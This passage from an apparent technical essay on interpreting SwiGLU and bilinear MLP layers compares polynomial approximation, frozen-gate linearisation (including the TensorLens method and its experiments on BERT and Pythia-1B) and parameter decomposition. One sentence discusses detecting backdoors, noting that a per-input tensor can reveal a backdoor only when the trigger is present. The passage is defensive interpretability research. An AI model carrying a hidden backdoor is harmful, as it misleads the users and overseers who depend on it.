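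The inputs to a language model's MLP layers are unlikely to follow a zero-mean normal distribution. If features are sparse, the activations will have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The inputs may also have a mean far from zero, in which case the quadratic part is no longer half the bilinear layer. A fit that is good on average can still be poor on the rare inputs that matter most for safety. A straightforward next step would be to measure the fit on the SwiGLU layers of a model such as Llama 3, using real text.

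Extending the approximation to a whole network would bring back the growth in degree that limits bilinear stacks. A reader commenting on *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* mentions unpublished experiments from 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. From what Riggs could gather, Redwood tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different orders, but the number of terms grew exponentially.

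### Exact descriptions for one input at a time

Another approach is to hold the gate fixed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* describes computing the Swish values for one input and treating them as constants, which makes the layer linear. For the unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the frozen gate at x = (1, 2) is 1.76, so the unit becomes 1.76x₁. At x = (−1, −2), the frozen gate is −0.24 and the unit becomes −0.24x₁. Each linear expression is exact for the input used to compute its gate.

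But the explanation depends on what we freeze, even though the unit's output at (1, 2) is the same either way. If we freeze the whole Swish value, that output seems to come entirely from x₁, although x₂ determines the Swish value. If we freeze only the sigmoid, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace neuron circuits, the unit becomes 0.88x₁x₂, and we attribute the output to both inputs.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an entire transformer. It freezes the attention weights, the scaling factors in normalisation, and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input. Every component is then linear, and multiplying them together gives one tensor that relates each coordinate of each input token to each coordinate of each output token. For a text of 128 tokens with 1,024 dimensions each, this tensor has about 17 billion entries. The paper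 usually reduces it to a table with one number for each pair of tokens.

Atad and colleagues tested whether the tensor identifies the tokens that matter by masking tokens in order of importance and measuring how much the model's final representation changed. In BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, the best version of their method scored 0.158, while existing ways of combining attention patterns all scored below 0.09. They describe the overall findings as less conclusive for models that generate text one token at a time, such as Pythia-1B, although their method always came first or second. They limited their experiments to models of about a billion parameters because the tensors use so much memory.

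They also averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to new cases such as "doctor". For most relations in Pythia-1B, this reproduced the model's answers more often than an earlier linear method. For some relations, including the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods did little better than guessing. One fixed map can therefore cover a group of similar inputs, but a researcher has to choose the group first.

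Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the input changes slightly, but one of the bound's two terms is the amount by which the model's output changes. An approximation that ignored the change in the input and repeated the old output would have an error equal to that term alone, so the bound doesn't establish that the tensor predicts how the model responds to nearby inputs.

Although *TensorLens* and the work on bilinear layers both use the word "tensor", they offer different kinds of explanation. The bilinear tensor is the same for every input, so a researcher can search it for behaviour that nobody has observed. The tensor in *TensorLens* is computed for a particular text, so it can explain a backdoor only if that text contains the trigger.

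### Decomposing the parameters

A researcher could also leave the activation function alone and use parameter decomposition. This means writing the weight matrices as sums of simpler pieces and searching for a set in which only a few matter for any one input. A piece might include parts of many hidden units, so the method doesn't depend on neurons being meaningful. It doesn't need a polynomial layer either, because the researcher can test a piece by removing it and running the model.

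The gate in a SwiGLU layer makes it harder to interpret pieces of a unit's weights separately. Suppose we split the gate vector into v₁ + v₂, and for some input v₁·x = 3 and v₂·x = −3. The gate value is Swish(3 − 3) = 0, but applying Swish to each piece separately gives Swish(3) + Swish(−3) ≈ 2.72. The effect of one piece therefore depends on which others are present. In a bilinear layer, where w is the unit's other weight vector, (w·x)(v₁·x + v₂·x) is always the sum of (w·x)(v₁·x) and (w·x)(v₂·x), so a researcher can work out the contribution of each piece of v from the weights alone. In a SwiGLU layer, the researcher has to decide which inputs to test and which other pieces to keep during the test.
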